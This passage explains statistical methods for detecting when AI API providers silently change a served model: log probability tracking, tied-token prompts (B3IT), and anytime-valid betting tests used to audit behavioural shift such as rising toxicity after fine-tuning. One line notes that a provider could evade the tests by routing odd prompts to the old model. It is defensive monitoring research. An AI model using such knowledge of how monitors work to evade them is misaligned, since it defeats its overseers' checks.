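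One of the rival methods, MMLU-ALG, uses benchmark scores. It asks 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra ten times each and averages the absolute change in pass rate per question, so it is already more sensitive than a plain average, in which gains and losses cancel. These are the results for the first five models, with the cost of hourly checks at the prices of GPT-4.1:

| Method | ROC AUC | Cost per year |
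|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for log probability tracking and MMLU-ALG overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so log probability tracking's overall lead in accuracy is uncertain. But MMLU-ALG costs about 2,400 times as much as log probability tracking, and Model Equality Testing about 1,000 times as much. Log probability tracking was also clearly better at finding small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was missing, while MMLU-ALG needed one in 16 to be missing and Model Equality Testing needed half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning whose first step moved the weights of one small model about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning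 did.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. None of the changes has been confirmed. When the researchers asked providers about changes they had suspected earlier, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

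Their alarm rule compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them and triggered only when S exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations. Such a strict threshold should make false alarms rare, but because the baseline moves, a change that spreads over several weeks could stay below the threshold, as it can with scores.

### Prompts with two tied tokens

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, they developed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities. At a temperature near zero, the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other, but a slight change in its weights can make it output the same one every time.

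The theory behind B3IT is a signal-to-noise ratio. A model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and one leads by a gap g, its probability at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Let d be the amount by which the gap moves for a given small change in the weights. The probability then moves by about p(1 − p) × d/T. That is the signal. The noise is the variance of a single sampled token, p(1 − p). Squaring the signal and dividing by the noise gives

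SNR² = p(1 − p) × d² / T²

With an exact tie, p stays at one half at every temperature, so SNR² equals d²/(4T²) and grows without limit as T goes to zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−g/T), which is faster than 1/T² grows, so SNR² goes to zero. For d = 1:

| Temperature | SNR² with an exact tie | SNR² with one token ahead by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 |
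| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 0.00008 |

Suppose an update moves the gap by 0.01. At temperature 1, a tied token's probability goes from 50% to 50.25%, and a one-sided test against a known baseline needs about 250,000 samples for 80% power. At temperature 0.01, the same update moves the token's probability from 50% to 73%, and about 25 samples are enough. If one token had started 0.1 ahead, the test at temperature 0.01 would need about 136,000 samples.

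Exact ties should almost never happen, but computers store logits with limited precision, which makes some of them equal, and numerical noise can change which of two close logits is larger. B3IT finds these prompts by trial and error, sending thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that don't always get the same first token. Three tries per prompt find three quarters of the prompts for which two first tokens are equally likely, compared with half for two tries.

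### The test on which tokens appear

In the idealised case, a model at temperature zero picks evenly among k tied tokens. The tester collects n₁ answers at the start and n₂ later, and reports a change if any token appears in one set but not in the other. An unchanged model causes a false alarm only if one of the sets happens to lack a token, and the probability of this is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

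The test misses a change only if all the answers are tokens that both versions can produce. Suppose these common tokens make up a share s₁ of the old version's tied tokens and a share s₂ of the new version's. With n₁ answers from the old version and n₂ from the new, the probability of a miss is at most s₁^n₁ × s₂^n₂.

With two tied tokens, 50 early answers and ten later ones, the false-alarm bound is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, since the term for the early answers is negligible. If the new version always picks one of the two old tokens, s₁ is one half and s₂ is one, so the probability of a miss is (1/2)⁵⁰, or practically zero. With only three later answers, the false-alarm bound rises to 25%.

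These bounds depend on the tokens being equally likely. If they appear 90% and 10% of the time, ten later answers will lack the rarer one about 35% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. The theory also doesn't fully describe real APIs. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than their behaviour at very low temperatures would suggest, for reasons Chauvin can't explain.

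In practice, B3IT uses five prompts with three later answers each. If any missing token set off an alarm, an unchanged model would trigger it in up to 76% of checks. Chauvin and colleagues instead calculated the total variation distance for each prompt, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' shares, and averaged it over the five prompts. If each of the five even ties collapses onto one token, the average is 0.5. An unchanged model reaches 0.5 only if the three answers to each prompt all agree, about once in 1,000 checks.

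They tested this version on an extended TinyChange, with nine models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and changes as small as removing one weight in a million. With hourly checks, B3IT reached a ROC AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At that price, the next-best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61. Reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year, and no setting of Model Equality Testing or MMLU-ALG reached 0.9. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

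### Fifty-three endpoints for 23 days

Chauvin and colleagues also ran B3IT on 53 commercial endpoints, once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. The rule may have missed others, because even when a model goes from choosing equally between two tokens to always choosing one of them, the distance is only 0.5.

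One of the eight changes has a known cause. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. It announced this in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have had no notice. Two other changes, both to a version of DeepSeek V3, may reflect a similar replacement. The researchers didn't identify the causes of the remaining five.

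### Any change or a harmful one

All these methods detect that a model's output has changed, but not whether the change matters to anyone. Their sensitivity makes this problem worse, because they can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which a customer would hardly notice. The paired tests on compressed models also showed that new chips or software can alter answers without making them worse on average.

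*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, so the alarm was correct, but nothing suggests that the answers got worse. In November 2025, the monitor raised no alarms for one model at the endpoint of its developer, Moonshot, but raised them at nearly every check of the same model at another provider, DeepInfra, which is too often to help find the one change that does harm.

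These tests also can't distinguish an improvement from a decline. The distances in all three methods stay the same if the tester swaps the old and new samples, so repairing a fault can cause the same alarm as introducing it. The size of the distance only roughly indicates the size of the effect. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies. Some pairs had a large distance simply because the two endpoints failed in different ways.

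Finding the cause takes further tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on resellers that asks five simple questions 50 times each, including requests to pick from a list of numbers or colours. A check costs between $0.003 and $0.048 and reliably reveals when a reseller has substituted another model. But changed settings can also trigger the alarm even when the model is the right one, and the test alone can't distinguish changed settings from a substituted model. If the tester has stored answers from the likely substitutes, comparing the reseller's answers with each set can identify the substitute. This works less well for modified copies of one model. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee could use log probabilities to recognise descendants of a known model, but not to determine which descendant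 an API was serving.

### What the cheap tests miss

Testing token probabilities can also miss harmful changes. A test of the first token won't detect a change that makes the model end its answers sooner. A fault that affects a small share of traffic is as hard to catch as it is with scores. When misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to Claude in August 2025, 15 independent test requests a day would have had only an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted request on any given day.

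Some endpoints don't allow these tests. Chauvin and colleagues looked for tied prompts on 131 endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. On two others, both serving OpenAI's gpt-oss models through Amazon Bedrock, the API hid the reasoning that came before the answer, so they couldn't see the first token. Some reasoning models show their reasoning or let the customer switch it off, but others must produce hundreds of tokens before they answer, which removes much of the saving. The server setup also matters. An earlier search found 50 tied prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4,720 requests on Anthropic's API, but none in 14,980 requests through Bedrock.

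Tied prompts may also stop working after a change, so the tester has to find new ones. Leshin and colleagues' monitor avoids this by using the same prompts for every model, but it needs 800 short requests per check, compared with B3IT's 15. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise odd prompts, such as a single "x", and send them to the old model. Providers can also block the tests unintentionally, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 for customers using it through OpenRouter.

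Chauvin thinks small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, so that customers can check their own uses. When providers don't disclose changes, Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log probability tracking as a cheap test to decide when to run an expensive one. Tracking also gives a date for the change, so a tester who has saved the old scores knows where to divide them from the new ones. The tester then needs far fewer new tasks than a detector such as ADWIN, which has to search for the dividing point.

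## Checking after every sample without raising the false-alarm rate

A customer who suspects that an API has changed wants to check the evidence as it arrives and stop as soon as it is clear. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because they assume a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. A 95% interval calculated that way misses the true mean 5% of the time. If the customer recalculates it after every new score and raises an alarm the first time it excludes the baseline, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and the overall rate rises above 5%.

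Successive checks on one growing sample share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than with separate daily comparisons, but it never stops growing. An unchanged model triggers an alarm about 19% of the time if the tester checks ten times at equal intervals, and about 32% with 50 checks.

The law of the iterated logarithm shows where this leads. For independent scores from an unchanged model, the average keeps straying from the true mean by about

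√(2 ln ln n) standard errors

however large n becomes. This number is about 2.0 after 1,000 scores and 2.3 after a million, and it has no upper limit. Sooner or later the average will therefore cross a line at 1.96 standard errors, and eventually a line at three or four as well. The average still settles on the true mean, because the standard error shrinks much faster than this factor grows, but the 95% interval around it shrinks slightly too fast to contain the true mean at every n. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, put the same point in terms of p-values: a tester who checks continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis in the end.

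An anytime-valid test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, however often the tester looks and whatever the reason for stopping. The matching interval is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on for which

P(μ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − α

An ordinary interval has this probability only for each n taken alone.

### Betting that the model has got worse

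Many anytime-valid tests work like a bet. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, before each task, bets part of it that the model will fail. If the baseline pass rate is 60% and x is the score, 1 or 0, the task multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(0.60 − x)

The tester chooses λ before seeing the score and keeps it small enough that the stake can't become negative. If the true pass rate is p, the expected factor is 1 + λ(0.60 − p). For a model that still passes 60% of its tasks, this is 1, so the bet is fair. The stake grows in expectation only if the pass rate has fallen below 60%.

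The tester raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm probability. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, guarantees that a fair or unfavourable bet starting with a stake of 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α, however long it continues. For example, if 1,000 testers each start with 1, monitor unchanged models and stop if they reach 20, they will have no more than 1,000 in total on average, because the bets are fair. An average of at most 50 testers can therefore reach 20.

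With λ = 5/6, the best choice for detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, each failure multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each pass by two thirds. A bad run might go like this:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Stake | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 25.6 |

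The alarm comes at task 12, when failures outnumber passes by eight. The probability that an unchanged model ever reaches that gap is (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%, which is within the 5% limit. A model that has fallen to 40% usually passes more often than in this run, so the alarm takes 40 tasks on average. A fixed-sample test needs 47 tasks to detect the same drop with 80% power.

If the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of g per task, the alarm goes off after about ln(1/α)/g tasks. For a drop from 60% to 55%, the best possible g is about 0.0051, which gives about 580 tasks. A tester who doesn't know the size of the drop can learn λ from earlier scores, because the guarantee holds as long as the tester places each bet before seeing its score.

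Betting also produces confidence sequences. The tester bets separately against each candidate value of the true mean, as in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and keeps the values whose stakes have never reached 1/α.

### Auditing a model for behavioural shift

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models. The test is intended for developers who keep fine-tuning a model after its safety evaluation, and for regulators who can access a model only through an API after certifying it.

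The audit has two phases. In the first, the tester measures the approved model's behaviour on a set of prompts, with a program that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and decides how large a change to tolerate. In the second, the tester goes through prompts one by one or in batches and compares the approved model's score b with the current model's score b′. Each prompt multiplies the stake by

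(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that converts a score into a number between −½ and ½, and ε is the tolerance. After each batch, the tester retrains φ on all the data so far to make the stake grow as fast as possible, then uses it on the next batch. For example, the network can learn to react only to very high scores, so the test can detect a change in the worst answers even if the average stays the same.

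The tolerance ε is a limit on the "neural net distance", the largest difference between the two models' averages of φ that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator is at most 1 + ε on average. Since e^ε is at least 1 + ε, the stake isn't expected to grow, and Ville's inequality applies.

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change at all, with ε at zero. They fine-tuned three open models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on unsafe answers and saved each one at ten stages. They scored the toxicity of the models' answers with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. Even for the versions of Llama closest to the original, the test raised an alarm in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts, and larger changes took fewer prompts to detect.

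To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, 24 times on up to 4,000 prompts, and checked after every 25. They also ran an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, at each of these checks:

| Model | Betting test | Repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma | 0% | 8.3% |

This is weak evidence that the betting test is better, because 8.3% is two runs out of 24 and 4.2% is one. The reason to trust the betting test is the proof, not this experiment. The ordinary test did surprisingly well. With 160 checks on independent samples, its false-alarm rate should have been far higher than the 5.6% it had over all 72 runs. The rate was probably low because both sets of answers came from the same prompts, which made their scores more alike than those of independent samples.

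Richter and colleagues then tuned Llama 3 on five groups of harmless tasks, such as translation and mathematics, and its average toxicity rose each time. The version tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic, exceeding even the "uncensored" model they had included for comparison. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the distance caused by different sampling settings, the test detected all five versions in every run. As the tolerance approached a version's actual distance from the original, the test detected that version less often and eventually not at all.

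But that distance is hard to measure. The estimates for two of the more toxic models kept rising as the network got more training data and hadn't levelled off when the data ran out. A tester who sets ε from a small sample may therefore set it lower than intended, and a long enough test could then raise an alarm over a change they meant to allow.

The test also needs a reliable scoring program, which doesn't exist for behaviours such as deception, and it isn't designed to find backdoors that ordinary prompts don't trigger. A tester who monitors ten behaviours can average the ten stakes, because the average is also a fair bet. But if only one behaviour changes, its stake must reach nearly 200, instead of 20, to raise an alarm. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) addresses the problem of testing many streams at once.

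Small changes remain hard to detect. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a betting test for model substitution stopped early when the models were easy to tell apart. But when the models differed only by a subtle change in temperature, it raised an alarm in 0.95% of simulated runs of 200 queries.

### What a tolerance lets through

Given enough data, an anytime-valid test with no tolerance will eventually raise an alarm over a trivial difference. Adding a tolerance can prevent this, but the test then allows any change smaller than the tolerance, even though such a change may matter.

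The translation experiments in the behavioural audit show both effects. Richter and colleagues set ε to the distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and the same model with worked examples added. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference. The examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's BLEU score only from 0.168 to 0.177, so ε was small (0.0072). A different model, Aya 23, scored 0.297, and the test distinguished it from Llama 3 in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

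For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the examples raised the score from 0.079 to 0.121, and the tolerance ε became 0.0604. The larger Aya model scored 0.123, 55% more than Llama with the simple prompt, but the test found no significant difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. It was probably working as intended, since the gap between the two models was about as large as the gap the tolerance allowed. A tolerance of 0.0604 also reduces the stake by about 6% at every prompt, so the stake rises only if the evidence grows faster than that.

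A tolerance also delays the alarm for a slow decline. If a tester tolerates a loss of five points and the model loses half a point a week, the model stays within the tolerance for ten weeks, even against a fixed baseline. With a moving baseline, where each approved version becomes the next baseline, the test may never detect the decline. Ten updates that each lower the score by four points can all pass, although the model has lost 40 points in total.

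A test may also fail to raise an alarm when the loss is larger than the tolerance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which the new version is 20 points worse, the tolerance is five points and the standard error is ten. A company that releases the new version unless the test detects harm will release it 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for a company that requires evidence that the loss is within the tolerance.

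A betting test can require such evidence too. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) run four bets at once and stop when they can call an update improved, worsened or negligible. A verdict of "negligible" requires two of the bets to succeed. Each stake has to reach 2/α, or 40 for a 5% error rate, because two of the hypotheses can be true at once and each could produce a wrong verdict.

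Zhou, Xie and Liu's test saves human labels by having an AI judge predict the result for every prompt and using people to correct the judge. People check a prompt more often when its result could fall far below the judge's prediction, however confident the judge is. If they instead checked mainly the prompts on which the judge is unsure, a wrong prediction on a rarely checked prompt would lead to a very large correction, so the test would have to keep every bet small in case that happened. With prompts chosen that way, the number of labels needed rose as the judge's accuracy went from 93.3% to 99.9%.

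### Valid bounds on a running mean

A confidence sequence can also go around the running mean, so that a tester may check it after every score. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, give a formula for one. ("Alignment" here means how well a mathematical model predicts the system it describes.) If N is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average before it, and scores lie between 0 and 1, the margin after t scores is

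[√(2.13·N·G + 1.76·G²) + 1.33·G] / t

G = 2 ln(π ln N / √6) + ln(2/α)

G contains the logarithm of a logarithm, which makes the margin shrink slowly enough to satisfy the law of the iterated logarithm. At a 60% pass rate and α = 5%, the margin is 7.3 points after 1,000 scores and 2.2 after 10,000, compared with 3.0 and 1.0 for an ordinary interval.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on Markov chains, which are systems that jump at random between states, rather than on language models. One monitor compared two models to determine which predicted a chain better. This took between 29 and 78 observations on average when one of the models was badly wrong. When it was only slightly wrong, the monitor needed between 63 and 562, and in four of 32 comparisons it had no result after 1,000.

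The bound allows repeated checks, but old scores still dilute the running mean. For a drop from a known 60% to 55%, the expected running mean crosses the two alarm lines after the following numbers of new tasks:

| Old scores | Ordinary line at 1.96 standard errors | Line valid at every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 820 | 2,700 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | 5,400 |
| 100,000 | 6,300 | 14,700 |

A tighter formula would reduce the last column, but the delay would still grow with the history.

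Monitoring a deployed model this way goes back to *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas. Their monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the running error rate exceeds the original rate by more than a tolerance, so that harmless shifts in the data don't trigger it.

Human labels are expensive, and prediction-powered monitoring supplements them with cheap automatic judgements. Suppose that an AI judge finds hallucinations in 38% of 80 conversations that nobody has checked. In 20 others, the judge finds them in 40% and people in 30%. The estimate is

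30% + w × (38% − 40%)

or 28% if the weight w is 1. The human labels correct the judge's bias, while the extra conversations reduce the variance. If the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones is 0.7 and the tester uses the best weight, 20 human labels and 80 automatic judgements are worth about 33 human labels.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this estimate with Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor. In one test, a small language model answered questions, and each step provided one human label and 15 automatic judgements. Questions the model couldn't answer began to appear at step 200, and its running error rate passed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1, a better judge, the alarm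 came at step 450, still 170 steps after the error rate passed the limit.

The Python library GLIDE includes a version of this monitor. In one simulation in its documentation, *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, an AI judge assesses 100 conversations a week and people check 20 of them. The true hallucination rate stays at 28% for 50 weeks, and the alarm threshold is 30%. A tester who calculates a new interval each week gets false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. The monitor raises none, although its settings allow a 30% chance of a false alarm over its lifetime.

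In a second simulation, the hallucination rate starts to climb after week 15 and rises by 35 percentage points over 30 weeks. It passes the threshold in week 18, but the true running mean, which includes the earlier weeks, doesn't pass it until week 25. The monitor raises its alarm in week 38, when the rate is about 55%. The weekly intervals give their first alarm in week 10, before the climb begins.

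GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* repeats the comparison on 250 simulated streams of 100 batches each. On unchanged streams, the weekly-style checks exceeded the 20% limit on false alarms, while the valid monitors' false-alarm rate stayed near zero. The valid monitors are therefore stricter than the limit requires, which slows detection. On other streams, the error rate jumped after 25 batches from 30% to between 42.5% and 52.5%, with the threshold at 35%. Larger jumps were detected more often and sooner, and the automatic judgements helped throughout.

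The simulations didn't include smaller jumps, which the running mean is slower to detect. After a jump of 12.5 points, the true running mean takes 17 batches to pass the 35% threshold. A jump of six points raises the error rate to 36%, which is above the threshold, but the true running mean takes 125 batches to reach 35%. GLIDE's *Monitors* acknowledges that a long stable history delays the alarm and suggests averaging only the most recent batches.

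### A lifetime limit or an average run length

Betting from the first day can delay the alarm, as a running mean does. In the earlier example, an unchanged model has about 200 more passes than failures after 1,000 tasks, and the stake falls below 10⁻³⁵. If the pass rate then drops to 40%, the tester has to win back these losses, and the alarm comes about 1,040 tasks after the drop instead of 40. Smaller bets lose less before the drop but also win more slowly after it.

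Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by adding a new stake of 1 before every observation. The total is

M = (1 + previous M) × (the factor for the new observation)

A stake that starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. But with a new stake at every step, a false alarm is eventually certain. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α, a false alarm takes at least 1/α observations on average. A threshold of 20 therefore guarantees an average of only 20 observations before a false alarm, whereas with a single stake it limits the lifetime risk of one to 5%. With a threshold of 10,000, detecting the drop to 40% takes at most 115 tasks on average, however long the model was stable before.

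Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested their monitors on clinical notes that an AI system drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. They used 30 earlier notes as the baseline instead of assuming an exact one, so the guarantee is approximate, though 30 notes were enough in their simulations. Monitors that learned what to measure detected the update much faster than those with a fixed measure. One also produced a description of the change, which was that doctors less often restructured the drafts or deleted unnecessary text. The update had apparently improved the model.

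A lifetime limit suits a question that the tester will settle once, such as whether a provider still serves the model that a regulator certified. A false accusation would be serious, and the test ends with the first alarm. An average run length suits open-ended monitoring, where an engineer investigates each alarm and restarts the monitor. A lifetime limit works poorly there because the 5% risk has to cover all future checks, so detecting later changes takes stronger evidence. Starting a new test with each model version avoids that, but a developer who allows a 5% risk for every version can still expect about one false alarm in 20 versions.
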